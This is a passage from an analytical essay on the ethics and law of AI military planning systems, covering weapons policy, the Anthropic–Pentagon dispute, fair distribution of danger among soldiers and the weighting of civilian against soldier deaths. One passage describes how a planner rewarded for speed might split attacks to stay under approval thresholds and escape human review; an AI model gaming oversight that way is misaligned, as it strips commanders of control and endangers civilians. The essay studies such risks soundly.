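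The main US policy on military autonomy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), has a different gap. It expressly excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which on an ordinary reading leaves out a program that writes plans for crewed units, even though the plans may determine where every weapon goes. The directive requires designers to build the weapons it covers so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. If the planner sent orders straight to armed drones that chose their own targets, the directive would cover the drones, and officials would have to decide whether the planner had become part of the weapon.

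The department's AI ethical principles, which the directive reproduces, apply more broadly, to the department's AI capabilities in general. One of them calls for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, and an unsupervised planner that no one could stop would conflict with it. It is unclear how much weight the principles carry. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, including some for tactical decision-making. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the ten projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the six tenets that grew out of the principles, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment.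 Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, too few to show how common the problem is, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

Trump's memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending in July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed the disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon, and no replacement appears to have become public since. Under the memorandum, the replacement should ensure that "AI systems" respect the chain of command, so it could cover planning systems. The memorandum also requires AI for national security to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed.

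The revision could also loosen the existing rule. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter what safeguards would accompany any change that "curtails the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement".

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a chapter that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and contrasts them with current systems, in which a human initiates the action. This is the transfer of initiative that worries Davidovic, and it moves the human from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and rivals' advances may require "completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere, the doctrine keeps commanders responsible for "priorities, effects,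 and timing" and warns against relying too much on AI. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The statement did not define "critical", so it is unclear whether choosing a brigade for a diversion would qualify.

International statements of principle address AI planning systems more directly than the rules for weapons do. In a position paper first issued in 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treated AI for military decision-making separately from autonomous weapons. It argued that these tools should support human decision-makers, not replace them, because the legal duties belong to people. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, from 2023, counts decision-support systems as military AI. States that endorse it accept that military AI should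 operate within a responsible human chain of command and that people should be able to deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. An unsupervised planner would be hard to reconcile with either commitment, but the declaration is not legally binding.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, have also covered more than weapons. The documents they produced are voluntary too, and neither the United States nor China signed the A Coruña declaration. Davidovic cites a warning about "the potential erosion of human judgment in decisions around the use of force" from a report by the global commission that grew out of the summits. The warning describes the problem with machine planning well, but it doesn't specify which decisions a headquarters should reserve for people.

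Binding rules are most likely to come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Davidovic quotes a December 2025 draft that calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that government experts later agreed on possible elements of an instrument. In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva had to decide what to do with those elements.

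The members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not authorise treaty negotiations. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries at the talks wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

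Even a strong treaty from this process might not cover an unsupervised planner. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. If a planner sends a bomber squadron to a bridge and the pilots release the bombs, people have carried out those functions, even though no person chose the mission.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, went to court over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but negotiations over how the military could use Claude later failed. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and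 the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. In February, Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Anthropic sued, claiming that the government was punishing it for its views.

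The Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed about the government's conduct. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found one designation unlawful. She wrote that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and could state no basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the legal question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

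Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

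Civilian control of the military is a serious argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a commander who depends on a tool in battle should not discover that its maker has disabled it. Trump's memorandum applies this idea to every supplier by requiring officials to ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as targeting companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

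In Anthropic's defense, declining to supply a product for a particular use is different from commanding an army. A government that dislikes an openly stated limit can buy from another company. Anthropic may also know better than its customer where the model fails. The case for Anthropic is strongest for limits agreed before a sale and weakest for restrictions that a customer discovers during an operation, which is why the two courts' different views of the risk of sabotage matter so much.

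Neither side's wording would have settled who controls a plan. A planner that directs human soldiers is not a fully autonomous weapon, and pilots who release the bombs can satisfy a demand that humans make the final decision to use force. "All lawful purposes" would not rule out an unsupervised planner either, because no law clearly forbids one. Whoever trains the model also influences how it interprets a phrase like "acceptable losses", and that influence remains even if the supplier places no restrictions on the model's use and never touches the software again.

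## May an AI decide which soldiers bear the danger?

Every battle plan exposes some soldiers to more danger than others, whoever writes it. But an AI's most useful plans may be ones no commander would have chosen, and those plans can put soldiers in danger where neither they nor their officers expect it.

### Plans that surprise commanders

Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* begins with a 2016 match of the board game Go between AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where experts thought no good player would. Fan Hui, a professional player acting as a judge, said afterwards that humans never play this move because "it's bad". AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Later commentators thought the move had won AlphaGo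 the game. Simpson uses the term "unpredictable brilliance" for an excellent choice that the experts watching can't recognize as excellent.

He expects advanced planning systems to have the same property. Commanders normally send infantry into a town, because enemy soldiers hiding in buildings can easily destroy tanks. A system might send a tank instead because it estimates that there are few such soldiers and that the tank can dislodge the defenders beyond the town before they finish digging in. The attack catches the enemy unprepared if the estimate is right, but if it's wrong, the crew dies somewhere it was trained not to go.

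Some of this brilliance comes from ignoring factors other than winning. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one. A military planner built the same way would choose a plan with a 90% chance of success and 500 expected deaths over one with an 89% chance and 50 expected deaths. Simpson also describes an AI that won simulated dogfights 5–0. It strongly favoured flying straight at its opponent and firing, an attack that human pilots may not practise because it is so dangerous. The simulator put nobody at risk, but if a planner assigned real crews to similar attacks, its advantage would come from the danger they faced.

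Simpson then compares a surprising plan with the range of plans that human commanders would probably have chosen. He argues that the surprising plan will almost inevitably redistribute risk among the soldiers, perhaps by putting some in a larger formation or a larger reserve. The soldiers may never find out, since a rifleman under fire doesn't know that a more ordinary plan would have put him in reserve.

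"Almost inevitably" is probably too strong. A program might find an unguarded ford and make the crossing safer for everyone. Simpson assumes that people will judge any surprising plan to be riskier than their own, but a plan can also be surprising because nobody thought of it. Human plans redistribute risk too, but a general who picks a brigade for the diversion at least knows that she is giving it a dangerous job. With a machine's plan, perhaps nobody has considered whether the change in risk is acceptable.

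### Sixty deaths or forty-five?

Suppose three groups of 800 soldiers must take a crossing, and two plans have the same chance of success. Plan A is the kind a human staff would write. Plan B comes from a planning system and has the first group cross early and draw most of the enemy's fire.

| Group | Expected deaths, Plan A | Each soldier's risk, Plan A | Expected deaths, Plan B | Each soldier's risk, Plan B |
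|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 2.5% | 36 | 4.5% |
| Second | 20 | 2.5% | 5 | 0.625% |
| Third | 20 | 2.5% | 4 | 0.5% |
| Total | 60 | | 45 | |

The argument for Plan B is that it cuts expected deaths by a quarter, every soldier's life counts equally, and the survivors can fight in the next battle. But that reduction depends on the forecast being accurate. If the first group lost 51 soldiers instead of 36, as many soldiers would die under Plan B as under Plan A. An error of that size is quite possible, especially for a plan unlike anything the army has tried.

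The case for Plan A is that it shares the danger equally. But equality can't be the only standard, because a plan that killed 30 soldiers in each group would be just as equal and worse for everyone. Anyone who prefers Plan A has to say how many extra deaths they would accept in order to share the danger equally.

A programmer would have to put a number on this. Suppose the system adds a penalty to each plan's total deaths for the gap in deaths between the most and least exposed groups, then chooses the plan with the lower score. The gap is zero under Plan A and 32 deaths under Plan B. If each death in the gap counts as 0.4 of a death, Plan B scores 57.8 against Plan A's 60, and the system chooses Plan B. If it counts as 0.5, Plan B scores 61 and the system chooses Plan A. The programmer could not work out which number is right from any amount of data about the river or the enemy.

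Fair shares of the danger don't have to be identical. Combat engineers clear minefields because they know how, and most soldiers would accept that as a reason. They would be less likely to accept that a group was sent first because its old vehicles cost less to replace.

### Lotteries and doubts about numbers

The philosopher John Broome argued that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are. In one of his examples, somebody has to go on a mission that will probably kill her. One candidate would do the job better than the others but would be no more likely to survive. Broome thought it might be right to send her but still unfair, because her talent doesn't weaken her claim to live. When people have equal claims that can't all be satisfied, a lottery at least gives each person a chance.

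A lottery works well at the crossing if the three groups are interchangeable. Before the draw for Plan B's three roles, each soldier's risk is the average across those roles, about 1.9%. That is lower than the 2.5% under Plan A, so all 2,400 soldiers would have reason to prefer the draw.

Drawing lots between groups of soldiers could lead to more deaths or even lose the battle, since one group may already be at the river while another has the boats. An AI's choice is no substitute for a lottery, because soldiers don't get equal chances just because they can't predict the choice.

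John Taurek, another philosopher, questioned in 1977 whether the number of people saved should count at all. He imagined a drug that could save either one person or five others. He denied that five deaths are worse than one simply because there are more of them, since nobody suffers the combined loss. He would have tossed a coin to decide who got the drug. On this view, 15 fewer deaths would not by themselves justify Plan B to the first group.

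Followed strictly, Taurek's view would let a general toss a coin to choose between losing one soldier and losing a hundred, which is very hard to accept. But Taurek allowed that public officials could be in a different position. The captain of a publicly owned rescue ship might have to save the larger number, because the citizens who paid for the ship have equal claims on it and could have agreed on that policy. An army is more like the ship's captain than the private owner of a drug. Taurek's argument could therefore allow an army to adopt a policy of minimising deaths, but the army has to justify the policy to the soldiers who will lose by it.

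### Justifying the plan to each soldier

Contractualism, a family of moral theories associated with T. M. Scanlon, requires that an action be justifiable to each person it affects. Contractualists compare individuals' objections one by one instead of adding them up. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends an ex ante version, in which the strength of people's objections depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome.

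At the crossing, the strongest objections to the two plans are equal. Soldiers in the first group can object that Plan B raises their risk by 2 percentage points, and soldiers in the third group can object that Plan A leaves their risk 2 points higher than necessary. The second group's objection to Plan A is slightly weaker, at about 1.9 points. A difference of one expected death in the third group would decide the choice, and no casualty forecast is that accurate. Plan A would win if the system expected five deaths there under Plan B instead of four, and Plan B would win if it expected three.

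Some contractualists give more weight to the objections of people who would be worse off. This view favours Plan A, because the first group would face a 4.5% risk under Plan B, while nobody would face more than 2.5% under Plan A.

The rival, ex post view considers how things turn out for people and, as Zameska explains, counts the full value of an outcome, however improbable it was. A soldier who dies under Plan A loses as much as one who dies under Plan B, so the strongest objections are again equal. If contractualists let numbers break such ties, they should choose Plan B. A standard problem for the ex post view is that it seems to forbid useful activities, such as building a bridge, in which somebody will probably die. The problem is less serious here because both plans will almost certainly kill people.

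The ex ante view appears to support a lottery for Plan B's roles, since the lottery improves everyone's prospects. But Frick restricts such arguments by requiring, roughly, that each stage of a policy be justifiable to each person at the time. Otherwise a government could draw lots to choose subjects for lethal medical experiments, on the grounds that the research improved everyone's chances before the draw. After a draw at the crossing, the general would still have to justify a 4.5% risk to the soldiers who lost.

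She could reply that facing danger is part of a soldier's job, which is not true of people whom a government forces into experiments. But the similarity is at least partly real. The second and third groups are safer under Plan B because the enemy is busy firing at the first.

An AI could apply any of these standards once somebody had specified it, probably more consistently than a tired staff, but it couldn't work out from the terrain which standard was right. A decision-support system could show the general each group's risk under both plans, but an unsupervised planner would apply whatever standard its designers had given it. They might have chosen to minimise total deaths because that is easy to program, without realising that they had taken a position on fairness.

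### When the same unit goes first every time

Over a whole campaign, Plan B can be safer than Plan A for every soldier if the groups take turns in its three roles. Suppose the army makes six such crossings, and the risks stay the same and are independent. Under Plan A, everyone has about a 14% chance of dying. Under Plan B without rotation, a soldier who is always in the first group has about a 24% chance, and one who is always in the third group has about a 3% chance. With rotation, everyone's risk is about 11%.

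Taking turns therefore makes every soldier safer than Plan A does. The objection to Plan B is much weaker if the group that goes first can expect to be in reserve next time, but much more serious if that group will always go first.

A system that optimises each crossing separately may well send the same group every time. Soldiers learn from each crossing they survive, which makes them the best candidates for the next and exposes them to more danger. Human commanders also overuse the units they trust. Software could do better by keeping a record of each soldier's accumulated risk, even when soldiers moved between units. But someone would have to program it to use that record, and to accept a plan with more expected deaths when the best unit had already borne its share of the risk.

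Repeated choices can also concentrate losses in one part of society. In the First World War, Britain raised some battalions from single towns, so one morning's fighting could kill many men from the same neighbourhood. A planner with no information about where its soldiers came from could concentrate losses in the same way in a modern army that recruits by region.

### What soldiers have agreed to

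Simpson compares soldiers with patients whose doctors use AI. A patient can reject a recommendation because nobody can explain it, even if this means accepting worse treatment. Soldiers on operations have no such choice. According to Simpson, they consented to a high level of personal risk when they joined, "at least in professional militaries", and must now follow orders.

Enlistment helps explain why a general may order volunteers into danger at all, but not which volunteers she should send. All 2,400 soldiers at the crossing may have signed the same contract, so the first group's signatures are no reason to give it the worst job.

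Enlistment may also not cover orders from an unsupervised planner. Soldiers agree to serve under commanders they haven't met and with weapons that don't yet exist, so one could argue that they accept new methods of command as well. But people who let someone else choose for them usually assume certain things about how that person will choose. A recruit who accepts a general's authority probably assumes that she will know a task is dangerous when she assigns it.

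The lottery suggests a better argument from consent. A recruit who doesn't know which group he will join has a selfish reason to accept a policy of minimising deaths, because it gives him a lower risk than sharing the danger equally would. The army could announce the policy at enlistment without revealing any plan. But the argument fails for recruits who can predict their roles. Someone joining a regiment that always crosses first would be agreeing to face more danger so that others could face less.

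The consent of volunteers is also less free than it appears, since some join at 18 because they need a job, and they can't resign on the morning of a battle. Conscripts haven't consented at all. Governments often justify conscription as a fair way to share the burden of defending the country, so a planner that keeps sending the same conscripts forward undermines the reason for drafting them. In a mixed army, sending volunteers first would turn their willingness to serve into a reason for giving them more than their share of the danger.

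### The commander's duty of care

Soldiers give up much of their control over their own safety, and in return their commanders owe them care. According to *The Armed Forces Officer* (NDU Press, 2017), Americans provide their sons and daughters in trust that their lives will be "risked reluctantly and expended parsimoniously". In Simpson's version of the duty, superiors may expose subordinates only to the risk that the military, as a collective, needs to take to achieve its objectives.

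This duty supports both plans for the crossing. Plan A wastes 15 lives across the whole force, but Plan B adds 16 expected deaths to the first group, which are unnecessary because Plan A is just as likely to succeed. Simpson thinks commanders must follow a machine's plan once their military knows that it achieves the objective better with less risk to people, but "less risk" could mean less total risk or less risk to the soldiers in the greatest danger.

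The political theorist Michael Walzer (1981) describes the duty in more detail in *Two Kinds of Military Responsibility*, first given as a talk at West Point, the US military academy (printed in Rains and McRee 1980). He says an officer is responsible upward, to his superiors and ultimately to the citizens, for doing his best to win. The officer is also responsible downward, to "each and every one" of his soldiers. He must minimise their risks, and must not continue battles that can't be won or seek victories that aren't worth the losses. His soldiers may blame him if he is careless with their lives. Walzer adds a responsibility outward, to civilians, which can conflict with the duty to protect soldiers.

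Walzer thought that the upward and downward responsibilities could be in tension but not directly contradict each other. A commander who sacrifices soldiers acts within his rights, provided that he keeps the sacrifice as small as he can. Walzer applied this even to the First World War, arguing that officers who prepared their attacks carefully, and called them off once they had clearly failed, did not act unjustly, even if that way of fighting was insane.

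This defends a general who knowingly orders a dangerous attack, but it does little to help her choose between the two plans. The aim of keeping the sacrifice small favours Plan B. But she is responsible to every soldier, so she must also justify her choice to the first group, and the total number of deaths is only part of that justification.

Walzer also said that officers must feel regret because they fight with human beings to whom they are morally connected. A planning system probably wouldn't feel regret, which is one reason to want a person to make the decision. Regret can lead a commander to look for another way across the river. But Walzer's example suggests that it offers limited protection, since the officers had every reason for regret and still ordered one futile attack after another. A program that halted an attack when losses passed a set limit might have saved more of those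 soldiers than their generals' feelings did.

### The order to hold Calais

In May 1940, German armoured divisions were cutting off the British Expeditionary Force in northern France. According to *Defence of the Channel Ports*, a chapter of the British official history, Brigadier Claude Nicholson reached Calais with his brigade on 23 May. He was supposed to relieve Boulogne, but the Germans had already blocked the way. Early the next day, the War Office told him it had decided on evacuation "in principle".

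That night Nicholson's superiors reversed the decision. They told him that the French commander had forbidden evacuation and that he must comply "for sake of allied solidarity", although the harbour no longer mattered to the BEF. They also told him that a British division had started marching to help him, but nobody had ordered it to go to Calais. Admiral James Somerville crossed the Channel to confer with Nicholson, who said that with more guns he could hold on for a time.

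On the afternoon of 25 May, Anthony Eden, the war minister, told Nicholson that the defence was a symbol of continued cooperation with France. History of War's *Siege of Calais, 23-26 May 1940* recounts that Eden, Winston Churchill and General Ironside, the head of the army, made the final decision at nine that evening, after dinner. The message to Nicholson, which HistoryNet quotes, ruled out evacuation and gave a more practical reason for holding out: "Every hour you continue to exist is of the greatest help to the BEF." Churchill later wrote that he felt physically sick at the table afterwards.

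The Germans took the town the next day. Nicholson died in a prisoner-of-war camp. According to the official history, it is doubtful that the stand did much for allied solidarity, but the defenders of Calais and Boulogne held two armoured divisions while the BEF protected its route to Dunkirk. The government had withdrawn most of the British brigade at Boulogne after two days. The soldiers at Calais met a worse fate because they were in a different port when the policy changed, not because they had done anything to deserve it.

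Calais shows that human commanders can deliberately sacrifice soldiers, and that they don't always give those soldiers true or consistent reasons. An unsupervised AI planner might have ordered the same stand, or it might have withdrawn the brigade as soon as the harbour lost its value.

The survivors did not think their superiors had wronged them. The official history finds no complaint in the records they wrote in captivity, and one regimental account ends, "It would not be easy to find any who regret the days of Calais." This is some evidence that soldiers can accept a deliberate sacrifice if they believe it helped others. But the survivors knew when they wrote that the BEF had escaped, and the soldiers who died could not give their opinion.

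### What an army owes the soldiers it sends

One view is that an army owes its soldiers a human decision-maker. Begines argues in *Special Trust and Confidence* that the trust the president places in officers must rest on each officer's personal moral autonomy, not on patriotism, valour or fidelity. If soldiers' trust in their commanders has the same basis, they have no grounds for placing that trust in a planner without moral autonomy.

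Soldiers also have a legal interest in human command. Corn explains in *Contemplating the true nature of the notion of "responsibility" in responsible command* that fighters must operate under responsible command to qualify as lawful combatants, a status that matters greatly if they are captured. A brigade's soldiers would probably keep this status even if software at a distant headquarters wrote the plan, because the brigade would still have human officers. An army that automated several levels of command would give its enemies a stronger argument that its soldiers were not lawful combatants.

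The obvious reply is that soldiers also want to live. If a human general rejects Plan B and orders Plan A, an expected 15 lives are lost as a result, and the soldiers who die gain little from having a person choose the plan, especially since at the operational level that person is usually a stranger to them. This reply is strong if the machine's forecasts are reliable and everyone agrees on what makes a plan better. In the crossing example, the forecasts are reliable only by assumption, and not everyone agrees on what makes a plan better.

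A more modest view is that soldiers deserve a reason for the danger they face. The Strategy Bridge's *Beyond the Band of Brothers* treats soldiers as agents who act on the state's behalf, rather than merely as its instruments. Agents can reasonably ask what they are risking their lives for. But an army often can't explain a plan beforehand. If soldiers making a diversion knew its real purpose, the enemy might learn it from a prisoner. The army can still record its reasons and give them later to the survivors and the families of the dead.

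According to an article in War on the Rocks, the more creative an AI's strategic judgment is, the harder it will be for commanders to understand at first. A language model could write a convincing explanation that had little to do with how it produced the plan, so a record of the alternative plans would be more useful. If the record showed that the first group's risk was 4.5% under the chosen plan and 2.5% under the next best, the soldiers' families would at least know what trade-off the army had made, even if nobody could explain every step of the calculation.

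The quality of a plan depends partly on how the danger is divided among soldiers, so an army has to decide how to divide it before it can build a machine that makes good decisions. This is true even if soldiers in war are owed only a good decision and not an explanation. The army could publish a rule, such as minimising deaths while limiting how often any unit takes the worst role, and let soldiers and legislators debate it in peacetime. Such a rule would also help human staffs.

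Soldiers also need some way to object. A colonel who believes her regiment's task is hopeless can call headquarters and argue. If she reported that the enemy had more guns than expected, an unsupervised planner could use that information and might revise the plan faster than a general would. But it could respond to the objection that her regiment had already gone first five times only if its designers had made it take past assignments into account.

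## How should a plan weigh soldiers, civilians and the enemy?

A program that ranks plans has to trade some people's lives against others', even if nobody has told it how. In the river crossing, the human staff's Plan A was likely to kill 60 soldiers and the machine's Plan B 45. If there were a town on the far bank, Plan A would also kill about 10 civilians and Plan B about 25, because its first group would fight its way ashore beside the houses.

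### Putting weights on lives

A simple program could score each plan by multiplying the civilian deaths by a weight, w, and adding the soldiers' deaths, then choose the plan with the lowest score. The weight is the number of soldiers' deaths that the program treats as equal to one civilian death.

| w | Plan A (60 + 10w) | Plan B (45 + 25w) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 | B |
| 0.5 | 65 | 57.5 | B |
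| 1 | 70 | 70 | Tie |
| 2 | 80 | 95 | A |

Plan B saves 15 more soldiers than Plan A but kills 15 more civilians, so the program chooses Plan B if w is below 1 and Plan A if w is above 1. As with the penalty for unequal danger, no forecast can show which value of w is right.

The choice also depends on how the program counts enemy deaths. Suppose 150 enemy soldiers would die under Plan A and 300 under Plan B. If a civilian counts as much as a friendly soldier (w = 1), the program chooses Plan A when it gives enemy lives any positive weight. If a civilian counts half as much (w = 0.5), it chooses Plan A once an enemy death counts for more than a twentieth of a friendly soldier's. A program can also reward killing, as COA-GPT's scoring did when it gave points for each enemy unit destroyed. With a credit of a tenth of a point for each enemy death, the program chooses Plan B unless a civilian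 counts for more than two friendly soldiers.

Whoever sets these weights largely decides between the plans before anyone has seen the river. That person could be a minister, a general, or an engineer at a contractor who needed a number to make the program run. Leaving civilians out of the score is still a choice, because it sets w to zero.

A fixed limit on civilian deaths also has problems. If the program rejects plans with more than 30 expected civilian deaths and otherwise minimises its own side's losses, it chooses Plan B and gives no weight to the first 30 civilian deaths. With a limit of 20, it rejects Plan B, and would do so even if its own side would lose 600 soldiers under Plan A.

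Some systems learn their priorities from examples, so they contain no explicit weight. A system trained on the decisions of commanders who usually preferred plans like B would behave as if w were below 1, whether or not those commanders would defend the preference. Testers could infer w by giving the system pairs of plans and finding the point where its choice changes. With a language model, that point might shift if they reworded the question.

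### What the law compares

An army can't meet its legal duties by minimising this sum alone. The proportionality rule, in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, requires it to weigh civilian harm against a "concrete and direct military advantage", such as destroying the guns that cover the crossing. The rule sets no ratio between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives, and it doesn't count enemy soldiers' deaths as harm. Sari, a legal scholar, describes proportionality as an absolute ceiling on the incidental civilian harm an attack may be expected to cause. The weighted sum has no such ceiling, because saving enough soldiers can outweigh any number of civilian deaths.

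The rule also applies to one attack at a time. If Plan B's 25 civilian deaths came from five artillery attacks, each of which destroyed an enemy battery and killed five people in the town, a military lawyer could reasonably approve all five. The rule wouldn't require anyone to ask whether 25 deaths were excessive for the crossing as a whole, or whether another plan would have killed 10. Britain and several other states say they judge the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its separate parts, but a campaign may contain thousands of attacks.

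Just war theory, the main tradition of moral thought about when and how people may fight, leaves a similar gap. The traditional theory applies proportionality to the decision to go to war and again to each act of war (McMahan, 2016, *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*), but a campaign plan lies between the two.

US practice shows how harm could build up unnoticed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes the non-combatant casualty value, a threshold for expected civilian deaths that determined when planners had to get a strike approved by the defense secretary or the president. According to leaked documents and testimony, the threshold was 30 deaths during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. It was an internal rule for approving strikes, not a legal limit.

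Fifty strikes, each expected to kill 20 civilians, would kill about 1,000 people without any single strike reaching the Iraq threshold. A program rewarded for speed might learn to split an attack with 40 expected deaths into two with 20 each, because neither would have to wait for approval. An unsupervised planner would have no one to approve the larger attack, so its designers would have to either forbid such attacks or let the software decide.

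Software could also help by keeping a running total of expected civilian deaths across every attack in a campaign, which a lawyer who reviews strikes one by one may never see. But somebody has to decide what total is too high and what happens when the campaign reaches it.

Article 57 of the protocol requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They may not decide to launch an attack if they expect the harm to be excessive. If it later becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, or that the target is not military, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. Civilians must get an effective warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, planners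 must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

The article also requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. This duty extends beyond attacks, so it is somewhat relevant to a plan to move a supply column through a town.

A planning system could be good at comparing hundreds of possible targets to find the one that endangers the fewest civilians. Cancelling an attack is harder, because someone or something has to notice during the attack that the facts have changed. Drinkall interprets Article 57 as requiring humans to plan attacks and be able to intervene, but the provisions he cites don't explicitly say this.

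The word "feasible" doesn't settle the choice at the river. Plan A would spare 15 civilians but lose 15 more soldiers, and the article doesn't specify how much danger an army must accept to spare civilians.

### How much risk must soldiers accept?

In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO bombed from high altitude to keep its aircrews out of range of Serbian guns, and its forces suffered no casualties. According to *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* (McMahan, 2010), these tactics killed more civilians than flying lower or sending ground troops would have. The dead included ethnic Albanians, the people NATO was fighting to protect.

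In 2005, Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, defended giving soldiers priority over some civilians. McMahan sets out two arguments from their work. The first is that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform" whose life is as precious as anyone else's, so the state needs a compelling reason to endanger him. The second is that a state has stronger duties to people under its effective control than to others. On this view, if its enemies operate among civilians in a place it doesn't control, the state isn't responsible for those civilians being there and need not endanger its soldiers to spare them.

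The argument became more urgent after Israel's invasion of Gaza in 2008–09. More than 1,000 Palestinians died, most of them civilians according to most observers. Ten Israeli soldiers also died, four of them killed by friendly fire. Many Israelis believed that Kasher and Yadlin's articles had influenced how Israel fought the war.

Margalit and Walzer, both philosophers, replied in the *New York Review of Books* in 2009. They argued that soldiers take on a risk when they put on a uniform and must not shift it onto people who have neither the training nor the capacity to injure others. In an example that McMahan quotes, soldiers come under fire from a rooftop. Margalit and Walzer say the soldiers should try to get close enough to find out who is inside or to aim directly at the fighters, rather than pull back and call for artillery that may destroy the building.

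Margalit and Walzer thought soldiers had the same duty to take risks to spare civilians, whoever the civilians were. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, a later critique, describes their view as requiring a commander to set the acceptable level of civilian harm as if the people at risk were citizens of his own state. To illustrate the view, Margalit and Walzer imagined Hezbollah seizing Manara, an Israeli kibbutz. Kasher and Yadlin objected that it mattered whether the army's state had effective control of the territory. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army never controls the territory it is attacking, or it wouldn't need to attack. Israel would have legal jurisdiction over Manara, but Hezbollah would control it. If Israeli soldiers should take risks to spare civilians there, a lack of control can't excuse them from doing so elsewhere.

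Shlomo Avineri, an Israeli political scientist, argued that no elected leader would endanger soldiers as readily to defend enemy civilians as to defend the country's own. Margalit and Walzer replied that a state must protect its own civilians against any attack, but foreign civilians only against its own attacks. They were asking only that soldiers avoid killing civilians in Gaza.

Bohrer and Osiel, two legal scholars, identify a third position in the work of David Luban, who values the lives of soldiers and civilians equally. None of these writers proposed a number for a computer, but their views correspond roughly to values of w in the program's score. Kasher and Yadlin's view corresponds to a w below 1 for civilians outside the state's control, and Margalit and Walzer's to a w above 1 for all civilians. Luban's corresponds to a w of exactly 1, so the two plans score the same.

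### Why one weight is not enough

McMahan agrees with Margalit and Walzer that soldiers should usually take the extra risk, but gives different reasons. He points out that Kasher and Yadlin's first argument doesn't support their conclusion, because if a soldier's life is as precious as a civilian's, that equality gives the soldier no priority.

He rejects the second argument with an analogy. A mother sends her son on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself, even if that means harming bystanders. She has a special duty to keep him safe, but she can't give him permission to harm people he would otherwise have to spare. Similarly, a state's duty to its soldiers can't entitle them to shift danger onto strangers.

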